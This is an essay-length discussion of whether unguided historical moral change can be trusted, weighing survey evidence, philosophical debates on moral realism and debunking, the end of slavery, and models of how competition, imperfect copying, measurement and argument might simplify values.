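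A society can also admire values without living by them, so it may not already hold all the values it thinks are better. A smoker can believe for forty years that his father was right never to smoke. Societies can be in the same position, and many have believed they were. The ancient Greeks told of a decline from a golden age, and Hindu tradition has a similar sequence of four ages.

### Do people think their own age is better?

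The belief in decline is still widespread. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 177 survey questions that had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had got worse, and the proportion was about the same in every decade. On 58 questions put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries, the figure was 86%. Mastroianni and Gilbert also asked 347 Americans to rate how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times. The average rating was 5.20 for the year the participant was born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20, and 4.28 for 2020.

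This counts against Konkvistador's claim that any society tends to see its own past as moral progress. It also exposes an assumption in the random-walk argument. A shrinking distance looks like improvement only to people who judge by their own present values and think their contemporaries live by them. Livy, whom Mastroianni and Gilbert quote, lamented Rome's moral collapse some two thousand years ago. He judged his fellow citizens by a standard he thought their ancestors had met.

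But most of the surveys were about conduct rather than values. Someone who thinks her neighbours have become less honest still values honesty and may be sure that she is right to. When asked about changes in what society accepts, many respondents did report progress: 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, 51% said the same about the treatment of people with physical disabilities, and 50% about the treatment of gay people. The belief in decline also weakens, disappears or reverses when people think about those who lived before they were born. So the surveys refute the claim that people always think things are getting better, but they provide little evidence about the narrower claim that people approve of their own moral standards and prefer them to those of 1700.

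Mastroianni and Gilbert consider the belief in moral decline an illusion. They looked at 107 survey questions about current morality that were asked at least twice, at least ten years apart. One example is whether the respondent had been treated with respect the day before. About 4.5 million people answered the questions between 1965 and 2020, and their answers did not become more negative. Mastroianni and Gilbert propose that people believe in decline because they hear mostly about the bad behaviour of strangers, while their own bad memories fade faster than their good ones. The survey answers are good evidence against the decline that respondents described. But they can't rule out a change in standards, since people in 2020 may have meant something different by "respect" than people did in 1965. If standards had dropped along with behaviour, the answers would have stayed the same.

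### Standards that both ages share

A comparison between two ages would not be circular if it used a standard that people held in both. One LessWrong author tries to separate the changes that pass this test from those that do not. In his clear cases of progress, some people who were once treated badly are now treated better. He thinks nearly everyone in history would have agreed that it is better for a person not to be a slave if that person would benefit from freedom and society would lose nothing. Defenders of slavery claimed that slaves were better off as slaves, which was almost always false, or that the benefit to others was worth the harm.

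Other changes have no such direction. People in the past would be appalled that we rarely see our second cousins and that we gossip about celebrities instead of neighbours. They might admit that our courts are fairer and more efficient than private revenge, but still ask how we became so meek about our honour. Societies also balance pride with humility, and honesty with tact, in different ways, and the author sees no sign that they are getting better at it. He expects both patterns to continue, so our descendants will treat more people well but also hold many values we dislike.

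This is a better account of history than either steady progress or a pure random walk, but the two kinds of change are hard to tell apart. One critic argued that if there are no objective moral truths, slavery and racism were partly terminal values too, because slave owners gave more weight to their own welfare than to their slaves'. On the eve of the American Civil War, a spokesman for Mississippi declared that the state would rather see every white man, woman and child die than live as the equals of black people. Another secessionist told poor whites who owned no slaves that abolition would cost them their rank. These people wanted slavery for more than the cotton. By their standards, abolition was the loss of something they valued for its own sake, much as the end of the village duty to cousins was for the grandmother.

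The author replied that someone who values close families can want them for everyone, and he saw no equivalent for slavery. He allowed that racism could become a terminal value, perhaps after starting as an excuse. The difference is real, but using it as a test favours values that people can want for everyone, and a slave owner who cared about rank would not have accepted that test. Another reader noticed that the original question leaves out what masters and slaves disagreed about. Freeing a slave always deprives somebody of the use of that slave, so agreement that freedom would be better if nobody lost anything shows little about what people valued when somebody did lose something.

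The division works best where the older view depended on a factual mistake, such as a racist's mistake about who counts as a person. If a planter made no such mistake and simply preferred to be a master, abolition was an improvement only by a standard he rejected. Family life may also be a less clear case of mere movement. The same critic suggested that strong local loyalties can damage larger-scale cooperation, as nepotism and organised crime do. If people valued their kin only for the help they gave, they might have accepted looser ties in return for a better-run society. The author thought people had valued family partly for its own sake, in which case something was lost.

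Karnofsky defines moral progress without relying on a standard that everyone has shared. He counts a change in values as progress only if the person judging it considers it an improvement, whether because it comes closer to objective truth, results from better knowledge and reasoning, or is good for some other reason. He calls himself a quasi-realist: he doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his choices after more learning and reflection. He compares this to taste in art, which he considers subjective, though he thinks some taste is worth cultivating. He expects most readers to see the growing acceptance of homosexuality as real progress, and he has little to say to those who see it as a random change.

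This makes progress coherent whether or not moral realism is true, and explains how someone can approve of a particular change without believing that history as a whole is improving. It does not answer Subhan, because a reader's approval of the example may itself come from the wandering that Subhan described. It also doesn't help anyone judge whether to trust the next change. A critic on LessWrong pointed out that an unreliable process can have good results for a while. Suppose moral ideas now spread mainly because they sound kind, and acceptance of gay people spread for this reason. The change would still be good, but the same process would also spread an idea that sounded equally kind but made people miserable.

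## Does the record of moral change give reasons to trust it?

A process that nobody fully understands might still deserve some trust if it kept producing good results in many different places. Michael Huemer believes moral change has done this. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he defines liberalism broadly, as the view that people are moral equals, that every individual's dignity deserves respect, and that nobody should use violence or coercion without good reason. He writes that almost every moral philosopher now accepts this view, but that illiberal views dominated most of history.

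### The case for moral truth

Huemer traces the change across nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, votes for women, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonial rule. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Medieval courts could put someone to death for stealing cabbages. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were by the time Huemer wrote. Every country has outlawed slavery. He finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

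He gives three reasons why this does not look like a random walk. The changes fit together as parts of one moral outlook, they have continued in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society. Since a random walk can also produce a long trend, the argument depends mostly on the number of societies. But many of these societies did not change independently, because Britain and France ruled much of the world and many former colonies kept British or French laws and schools.

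Genes change too slowly to explain the trend. Huemer points out that the decline of racism in the 1960s was not caused by a gene dying out. Culture changes fast enough, but that doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Huemer's answer is that people can discover some moral truths by reflection, much as they discover mathematical ones, though bias usually gets in the way. In any society a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and can recognize some of the errors in its norms. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions, but he excluded atheists because he thought an oath could not bind them. Once religious toleration was normal, later reformers could see that atheists deserved it too. Huemer expects such reformers to win more often than they lose, because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers,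 professors or politicians.

Huemer argues that slavery's injustice can explain why it ended, even if injustice cannot cause anything. In his view, an explanation need not name a cause if it shows that the event was predictable. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, slavery is seriously unjust, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, then slavery was likely to end.

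The weak point in Huemer's argument is the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Influential people can spread bad ideas as easily as good ones, and in the early twentieth century many professors and writers supported eugenics. Huemer's argument requires reformers to be right more often than wrong, but his evidence is mostly that their successes look right to us, which Konkvistador would say was bound to happen.

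### The case without moral truth

Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, explains the same trend without appealing to moral truth. Most people dislike being bullied and resist when they can. Among nomadic hunter-gatherers, men do not let another man order them about, and Cofnas thinks this began when ordinary men banded together against tyrants. Farming later fed populations too large to manage without rulers, and hierarchical societies with armies destroyed or absorbed their neighbours. Revolt became much harder than it had been for a dozen hunters facing one bully. On this account, the modern liberal trend is partly a slow return to the social order that existed before farming.

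A successful revolt also inspires other people to claim rights. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. But French revolutionaries proclaimed equality and then banned women's political clubs in 1793. Cofnas asks why people who had supposedly discovered a moral truth about equality failed to apply it to anyone else. Huemer can explain this, because he expects reformers to be only a little ahead of their neighbours morally, as Locke was, but self-interest explains the pattern at least as well.

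Cofnas also thinks that some of Huemer's evidence reflects what people could achieve rather than what they valued. The American murder rate has roughly halved since the 1990s, but nobody supposes that Americans disapproved of murder less before then. A Yanomamö warrior in the Amazon told an anthropologist that his side was tired of killing but could not trust its enemies to stop. Strong states make such truces possible. As violence becomes rare, people grow more sensitive to it and sympathise more easily with strangers they no longer fear.

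This weakens Huemer's complaint that his opponents must rely on coincidence. The same dislike of mistreatment and capacity for sympathy could have worked against slavery, torture and war. Cofnas does not prove that they did, and he calls all such explanations of moral beliefs speculation about what could have happened. He concludes that convergence by itself supports neither moral realism nor anti-realism.

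Hopster, in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, goes further and argues that anti-realism explains the history better. According to Cofnas, Hopster attributes convergence to trade, conformity and shared experiences such as the world wars, and thinks the resulting global culture is liberal partly by accident. If so, the trend gives little reason for confidence, because the same forces could have spread an illiberal culture just as widely.

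### What debunking leaves standing

Cofnas offers a debunking explanation of liberal values. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024), a paper about which values to give AI systems, illustrates debunking with a hypothetical pill. Someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia learns that he once took a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief may still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild there), but he has lost his reason for holding it. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false.

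According to an evolutionary debunking argument, a value is unjustified if natural selection shaped it, because natural selection does not track moral truth. Some philosophers apply the argument to all moral values, and others only to particular ones, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. Huemer welcomes the narrower version. He thinks evolution explains why people favour their own group and hate adultery, whereas belief in human equality goes against the attitudes evolution would have given them. Cofnas replies that evolution also produced empathy, because empathy led animals to help their relatives and partners who would return the favour.

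The man who took the pill can check his belief about baobabs in a botany book. Realists and debunkers disagree about whether careful moral reflection can provide a similar check on moral beliefs, or whether it only relies on the same influences that produced them. Either way, debunking gives no reason to go back to older values, because they also have evolutionary and cultural explanations.

Konkvistador's question was also slightly different. He asked whether moral change selects for what we care about, which it could do even if there were no moral truths. Someone who cares that people do not get beaten can find Cofnas's account fairly reassuring, because victims resist beatings and onlookers sympathise with them. It is less reassuring about values that lack such defenders, such as the duty to take in one's cousins.

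### When concern for outsiders grows

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that moral progress depends heavily on circumstances. In a 2016 article summarised by Cofnas, they propose that human moral psychology adapts to signs of danger. For our ancestors, strangers might bring disease, compete for food or attack, but they might also be partners for trade or marriage. People therefore evolved to restrict moral concern to their own group when outsiders seemed threatening, and to extend it to outsiders who seemed safe. Prosperity and security make morality more inclusive, but an epidemic, a famine or a politician who persuaded people that a minority was dangerous could reverse the change.

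Cofnas objects that this cannot explain the improved treatment of women. Men denied women the vote because women had less power and men could ignore their wishes, not because men feared infection or attack.

Buchanan and Powell's book also discusses how unequal power can distort moral judgement. It describes a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from an aristocratic woman in France before the revolution. After some affectionate remarks to her daughter, she mentions that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and will hang others, and she approves of the example. These were her neighbours, but great inequality had made her unable to see them as suffering people. Inequality can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. For example, a society that keeps women out of schools will see few learned women, and may conclude that women cannot learn.

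For this reason, Buchanan and Powell put more trust in moral judgements that people reach with good information, open criticism and fewer inequalities of power. This partly meets Konkvistador's demand for a way to check moral views. People can test factual beliefs that bear on equality, for example by opening a school to girls and seeing whether they learn, though they can't test equality itself as they would check a sum by counting pebbles. Correcting factual mistakes may not be enough, however, because an aristocrat who knew that peasants suffer might still not care. Buchanan and Powell treat even their own list of types of moral progress as provisional.

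Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* is more optimistic, though it doesn't claim that progress is guaranteed or has a final goal. Sauer thinks progress happens more in institutions than in individual minds. Growing societies draw more people into cooperation on fairer terms, and science discredits beliefs that some groups are inferior. People who try new ways of living show their neighbours that an oppressive rule was unnecessary. Institutions then preserve these gains, so each generation doesn't have to start again. Sauer doesn't think any of this requires moral truths. He even denies that there is a convergence in values for such truths to explain, because he thinks cultures have always shared their basic values.

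Some of these mechanisms have also worked in the opposite direction. Cofnas cites a study by Peter Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets of six historical empires, in which every tenfold increase in population came with another level of hierarchy. The growth that gave people more partners to cooperate with also put more levels of rulers above them. Sauer accepts that the mechanisms need the right institutions. The case for trusting moral change therefore depends on how societies get those institutions. If people have to design them, the improvement is no longer wholly unguided.

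The anthropologist Manvir Singh argues in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (2026) that people keep practices that seem useful for their goals, so separate societies arrive at similar ones, such as lullabies and hero stories. *Moral progress as a counter-attractor* (2026), one of the commentaries on his article, objects that this explains convergence but not moral progress. According to the commentary, people depart from their group's narrow interests when they grant moral status to outsiders or give up cruel punishments, and empathy, reflection and institutions help them do so.

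The objection is too hasty about punishment. Anyone who might one day be falsely accused has an interest in milder penalties, and slaves have an obvious interest in freedom. Selection for usefulness can produce both reforms if the people who suffer under a practice gain a say in whether to keep it. The growing concern for animals is harder to explain with Singh's model, because animals have no say.

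### Are values still converging?

Huemer's argument assumes that societies are converging. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this using answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected in seven rounds of the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2022. To measure how far apart the countries were, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them for each country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages.

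The countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, a later discussion of the result, reports that divergence between the countries grew by 28% across all 40. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between their first and latest surveys, the share of Australians who named obedience fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%.

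The survey has added countries over the years, which could have created a false appearance of divergence. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Differences among them were larger in both later decades than in the 1990s but did not grow significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s, which suggests that the divergence was real but slowed.

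Countries' values can grow further apart even when most countries are moving in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. If every country eventually made the same change but some started earlier or moved faster, differences would first widen and then shrink as the leaders neared the top of the scale. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis by Santos and colleagues in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards more independent values, such as self-expression, between 1960 and 2011. Huemer could say that the World Values Survey data come from the middle of such a change.

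But on the seven questions with the greatest divergence, average views in Asia and Africa stayed roughly stable, and Pakistanis moved away from the liberal answer on obedience. Neighbouring countries also became more alike. The standardised association between geographical closeness and similarity of values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last, which suggests that several regional moralities are forming rather than a single global one. Still, the questions that diverged most concern private life, such as divorce, abortion and euthanasia, and societies could disagree about these for centuries while agreeing that nobody should own slaves.

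Even where people's values converge, they may be copying. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna's study of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, more educated people held values significantly closer to American ones than less educated people did. Huemer might expect this if education helps people recognise moral truths. Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems still reflect their Western origins. If he is right, graduates around the world agree partly because the same culture influenced them, so they did not reach their values entirely independently. The study compares people with different levels of education, so it does not establish that schooling changed anybody's values.

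### Why slavery ended

Historians and philosophers explain the end of slavery in several ways, and which explanation is right affects how far anyone should trust moral change. One theory is that slavery suited farming better than industry, so it lost its advantages as economies industrialised. A similar theory is that the short growing season turned the American North against slavery. Huemer replies that if the cause was economic, it would be a coincidence that votes for women and disgust at torture spread in the same period. This reply is weak, because industrialisation also brought wealth, cities and schools, which might have promoted all of these changes. A better reply is that British slave owners were not eager to give up slavery as a bad investment. When Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, it paid them £20 million in compensation. If profit did decide the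 matter, abolition gives no reason to trust moral change, since slavery could return wherever it became profitable again.

Moral argument would be a better reason to trust moral change. Abolitionists circulated drawings of the conditions on slave ships, which showed many people facts they had never had to face. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) to awaken sympathy for enslaved Africans, and it became one of the best-selling books of the century. If such appeals changed minds, part of the change was a response to facts and so was not drift. But Cofnas notes that Stowe portrayed slaves as childishly helpless and harmless. Some of her readers' sympathy therefore rested on a false picture, and they might have felt less for slaves who fought back.

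In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown emphasised how contingent British abolitionism was. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without organising against it. In Brown's account, the American Revolution changed this, because the quarrel over liberty made slavery an embarrassment and gave campaigning against the slave trade a new political value. MacAskill draws on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* to argue that abolition was not inevitable and that slavery might have survived into the industrial age. Abolition in the United States took a civil war that the North might have lost, and in which around 700,000 soldiers died, by Buchanan and Powell's figure. Britain also used treaties and its navy to suppress the slave trade abroad, so the dozens of countries that came to reject slavery did not do so independently.

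These explanations are compatible. The moral arguments may have been good but still needed a political crisis before enough people acted on them. If so, the quality of moral arguments has some influence on unguided change, but not enough for good arguments to prevail reliably.

### From past results to future ones

Suppose someone counts Huemer's nine issues as nine successes and no failures. A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that the next trial will also succeed. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, then after n successes in n trials the chance is

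(n + 1) / (n + 2).

With nine successes, this is 10/11, or about 91%. But the rule assumes that the trials are independent apart from their shared success rate. If the nine reforms all followed from the spread of one ideal of equal respect, the record is closer to a single success, and the chance falls to 2/3. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, which no number of past successes can establish.

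The critic who suggested that moral ideas might spread because they sound kind had Goodhart's law in mind. Named after the economist Charles Goodhart, it holds that a good indicator tends to become a bad one once people or processes optimise for it. Suppose that how kind an idea sounds is the sum of how much good it does and how attractively its supporters present it, and that the two vary independently, with standard deviations g and p. The correlation between sounding kind and doing good is then

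g / √(g² + p²).

While a society still has slavery and public torture, reforms differ greatly in how much good they do. If g is 3 and p is 1, the correlation is 0.95, and choosing what sounds kind works very well. Once people have made the obvious reforms, the remaining proposals may differ mainly in their presentation. If g is 1 and p is 3, the correlation falls to 0.32, and choosing in the same way gives much worse results.

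The critic had no specific example of a harmful change and considered it an open question whether unguided moral change deserves trust. The numbers here are invented too, but they illustrate why anyone relying on the record needs to know which conditions produced it. If Cofnas is right about the mechanism, good results are most likely where those who suffer can resist or attract sympathy, and people who will live three hundred years from now can do neither.

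## Do social processes make values simpler?

A society could abolish slavery and torture and still lose many smaller things that people care about. Konkvistador feared something like this when he wrote that evolution might grind down complex values. Random change wouldn't necessarily do so, because it could add values as easily as remove them. His fear is justified only if some process favours simple values over complex ones. Competition, imperfect copying, measurement, argument and the pursuit of status might each do this.

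### Competition

Living by some values takes a lot of resources. Suppose one village feeds every cousin who turns up, while the next village uses the same amount of grain to raise more children. The second village grows faster, settles more land and may eventually conquer the first. The duty to cousins then becomes rarer, even if nobody changes their mind about it.

The speed depends on the cost. If a value reduces its holders' growth by a fraction s per generation compared with everyone else's, then after n generations the ratio of holders to non-holders is

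starting ratio × (1 − s)ⁿ.

If 99% of people start with the value and s is 5%, they stop being a majority after about 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years. If s is 20%, this takes about 21 generations, or about 500 years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme version of this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), in which humour, love, art and sport die out because minds that only work outcompete minds that also enjoy themselves. The blogger Scott Alexander tells a similar story about rats on an island. While food is plentiful, the rats make art. Once the island is full, rats that give up art to look for food survive slightly more often, and after enough generations no rat makes art. In both stories the population starts with many values and keeps only those that help their holders survive and multiply.

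In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the spread of farming to show that competition can take the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than foragers. This is good evidence that competition can spread a way of life whether or not people like it, but weaker evidence that competition simplifies values, because farmers also acquired concerns that mattered little to foragers, such as who should inherit a field.

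Many costly practices survive today. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. He gives two reasons why this freedom might not last. People now earn far more than they need to survive, but if fixed resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth could eventually bring incomes back down. Technology has also changed too quickly for selection to finish its work. A practice that needs 90 generations to take over will not do so if the conditions that favour it last for only three. If technology stopped changing, selection would have time. (Whether competition between cultures has already become too weak to remove harmful values is a separate dispute.)

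Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. Nintil argues that niceness could win if people were only 95% selfish. That may be true where a little generosity lets a whole group cooperate. But generosity doesn't help the artistic rats, because a rat that spends its time on art goes hungry however unselfish it is.

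A better reply to Alexander is that competition often rewards values that people are glad to have. A coffee grower has to please customers and offer wages that workers will accept. Nintil's *Why values change* lists a theory, which it attributes to Friedrich Hayek, that societies that respect property and contracts grow richer and that less successful societies imitate them. But these rewards depend on who needs whom. Once the grower can buy a machine that picks coffee, competition no longer gives him a reason to care what the pickers want.

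Competition might also stop shaping values altogether. Someone who loves art could compete ruthlessly, win, and use the winnings for art later. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum replies that this plan requires heirs who still love art, and that it takes effort to ensure this. People who don't mind what their successors value can expand more recklessly. Some countries, for example, lost control of their colonies but gained lasting influence through them. But people who pass on their values faithfully will have more successors like themselves. The contributor expects these opposing pressures to favour an intermediate degree of faithfulness, and puts the chance that competition will continue indefinitely at more than 30%. That is a guess about a future run largely by AI systems, and nobody has the data to test it.

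Assadi suggests a way to set a lower limit on the probability that competition decides the future. He thinks that a world government, strong coordination among many states, or defences good enough to let a community ignore its rivals could each prevent this. Anyone who thinks competition would inevitably decide the future without any of them can multiply the chances that each fails to appear, given that the previous ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the probability is at least 12.5%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure, but he argues that people would need to be very confident about at least one of the three conditions to dismiss the possibility.

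### Imperfect copying

A child has to infer her grandparents' values from what they do and say. Researchers call it iterated learning when people learn a behaviour by observing others who learned it the same way.

*The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes the standard experiment, which the linguist Simon Kirby and his colleagues devised. They invented 27 random words for 27 moving objects, which came in three shapes, three colours and three patterns of motion. A volunteer studied the language, then typed the words for some of the objects. The next volunteer learned from those answers, and so on down the chain.

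People in such a chain fill gaps in their memory with patterns they think they have noticed, so the next learner sees a clearer pattern. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews computer simulations that work the same way. The simulations start with random languages and end with ones in which each part of a word stands for part of its meaning. Up to a limit, this happens faster when each learner sees less of the language.

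A language can become simpler in this way without expressing less. A fully regular language for the 27 objects needs only nine parts, three each for shape, colour and motion, but can still name every object. In one simulation that Kirby reviews, the early languages were larger and more complicated than the later ones but expressed fewer meanings. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015), Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues explain such structure as a trade-off between learning, which favours languages that people can compress, and communication, which favours languages that distinguish one meaning from another. If nobody had to communicate, the easiest language to learn would have a single word for everything.

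Moral rules could lose distinctions as they change, or they could keep them. "Help whoever needs it most" is shorter than a list of duties to each kind of relative, and it also covers strangers, but it drops the idea that a cousin has a special claim to help. Speakers keep distinctions in their language because other people would misunderstand them otherwise. It is unclear whether anything in moral life has the same effect. Arguments over hard cases might, since they force people to explain why two similar cases deserve different treatment.

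Learners also bring their own expectations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which applies this research to language models, relies on a proof by Griffiths and Kalish. They showed that when learners use Bayes' rule to combine what they see with what they already expect, a chain of such learners converges on the learners' initial expectations.

For example, suppose every child starts by giving an 80% probability to the view that people owe help only to close family and 20% to the view that they also owe it to cousins. The child sees one act by a parent, which reflects the parent's real view 90% of the time, updates by Bayes' rule, and adopts each view with the resulting probability. A child who sees a parent act as if cousins count still has a 31% chance of adopting the narrower view. In a family that starts by including cousins, the chance that the current generation holds the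 narrower view is 37% after one generation, 57% after two and 77% after five. It levels off at 80%, whichever view the family started with.

So copying makes values simpler only if people are already inclined towards simple ones. If elaborate duties to cousins came naturally to children, copying would bring those duties back after a society had lost them. The result also depends on how learners choose. If each child in the example adopted whichever view now seemed more probable, the family would settle at 50%.

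Volunteers converge in this way. In an experiment by Kalish and colleagues, described in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, chains of people learned a relationship between two quantities. Within one to four generations they had settled on a straight rising line, whatever relationship they began with. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (Cornish, Dale and colleagues, 2017) found that sequences acquired language-like structure even when volunteers only had to memorise and recall them. But *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) notes that not every aspect of language becomes more regular over time. In the simulations in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), a fraction of a bit of extra communication capacity could decide whether knowledge kept accumulating or stopped growing.

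Together, these results are strong evidence about how people pass on invented words and patterns in a laboratory, but they apply to values only by analogy. Children see their parents act thousands of times, and parents correct them when they draw the wrong lesson.

### Lost skills in Tasmania

Copying can also destroy things that learners are trying hard to keep. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Tasmanians then lost several valuable technologies over about 8,000 years. At one site, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these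 and hundreds more.

Henrich explains the losses with a model in which N people all try to copy the most skilled person among them. Most fall short, because it is hard to work out a complex skill by watching. The most common result is a shortfall of α. Results also vary by an amount that depends on β, so a few lucky or inventive learners surpass the person they copied. The average change in skill per generation is

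−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The number 0.577 comes from the skewed distribution that Henrich uses, in which the average learner does somewhat better than the most common result. The term β·ln N is the distance between the average learner and the best one, whom everyone copies next. This distance grows with the size of the group because a larger group is more likely to contain an exceptional learner.

Skill holds steady when the formula equals zero, which happens when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 7, this is about 616 people. A smaller group gradually loses the skill, and a larger one improves it. Harder skills need many more learners to hold steady.

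| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to maintain it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 10 | about 12,400 |

A group of 1,000 would therefore get better at the two easier skills and lose the hardest. Henrich thinks something similar happened in Tasmania, where people made minor improvements to some stone tools as they lost more complex technologies.

The loss of a taste for fish is the closest thing to a lost value in this history. Henrich reports that fish bones disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and that European visitors later described Tasmanians' disgust at the idea of eating fish. But at least one archaeologist has argued that the bones came from the stomachs of seals and that Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich notes that his model doesn't depend on who is right.

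Other researchers question Henrich's model. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that it makes strong assumptions about how skills are distributed among learners and how selectively people choose whom to copy. The model also lets everyone learn from the best person in the whole population. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, gives people realistically small networks instead and finds that population size then has little effect. Network size and the rate of copying errors usually matter more.

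The evidence from real societies is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex tools. They acknowledge that earlier tests gave conflicting results, and some archaeologists now have little confidence that population size explains the changes they find in ancient cultures.

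Henrich's equation isn't restricted to tools, but applying it to values is also an analogy, and a looser one than the analogy with the laboratory chains. People can see whose fishhooks catch the most fish, so they know whom to copy, but they have no comparable way to agree on who has the best sense of duty. Most people also now live in societies far too large for the model to predict any loss. If the model applies to values at all, it probably applies to those that few people practise and that are hard to put into words, such as a small religious order's way of sitting with the dying.

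### Measurement

Applicants to American law schools once had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. One school might be good at legal theory, while another might train lawyers to serve poor people nearby. Then *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking the schools on a single scale, and many applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder to describe how institutions can simplify people's values. Value capture happens when a person with rich and subtle values starts to use an institution's simplified version of them, usually a number, as a guide to what matters. Large institutions need measures that strangers can understand without knowing the details of each case, so they leave out whatever takes local knowledge to appreciate.

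Value capture is worse than the failure Goodhart's law describes, because people who chase a bad measure may still want what it was supposed to measure. A dean who manipulates her school's ranking to save its free legal clinic still values the clinic. If she closes the clinic to improve the ranking and sincerely believes the school is now better, the ranking has captured her values.

Espeland and Sauder's research is good evidence that rankings changed how schools and applicants behaved. It is harder to show that rankings changed what people ultimately cared about. An applicant might care about rank only because employers do, and forget about it once she has a job. Many people can also easily stop using a simple measure. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier, and finds himself pacing his bedroom at midnight to raise his count, can take it off. This is harder when a measure controls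 admissions, wages or promotion, because people then have to think about it every day. How often value capture happens across a whole society is unknown.

### Argument

Even good moral arguments might make values simpler, if some kinds persuade more people than others. Psychologists often sort moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the United States, liberals respond mostly to harm and fairness, while conservatives respond to all five. An argument from harm can therefore persuade almost anyone, including people who would not respond to an argument from purity.

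Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues built a theory of opinion change on this difference in *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019). They predicted that positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness would gain ground among both liberals and conservatives, and that opinion would move faster where this advantage was greater. They tested these predictions on 74 moral issues in 44 years of American polls and reported that all held with high accuracy. The theory also explains why opinion on gay rights changed especially fast.

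Conservatives would move too, even though they respond to arguments on both sides. In a simplified version of the theory, half the population is liberal and half conservative, and people change their minds only after meeting someone who gives them an argument they accept. Harm and fairness support position X, while purity supports its opposite. Let x be the share of the whole population that holds X, l the share of liberals and c the share of conservatives. If r is the rate of persuasive meetings, then

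change in l = r·x·(1 − l), and change in c = r·(x − c).

Liberals can only move towards X, and as they do, they raise the population average, which conservatives move towards. Eventually everyone holds X, although half of them would still find the purity argument convincing if they heard it.

The theory would be circular if liberals and conservatives disagreed about which arguments support which positions. For *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (2021), Vartanova and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and the United Kingdom and found broad agreement, including across political groups. This strengthens the theory, but it doesn't show that arguments caused the change in opinion. Americans also became richer and better educated during those decades. *Why values change* warns that wealth, technology, low rates of disease and liberal values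 tend to go together, so rival explanations are hard to tell apart. Harm and fairness don't prevail everywhere either, since Pakistanis came to value obedience more in the surveys that Jackson and Medvedev analysed.

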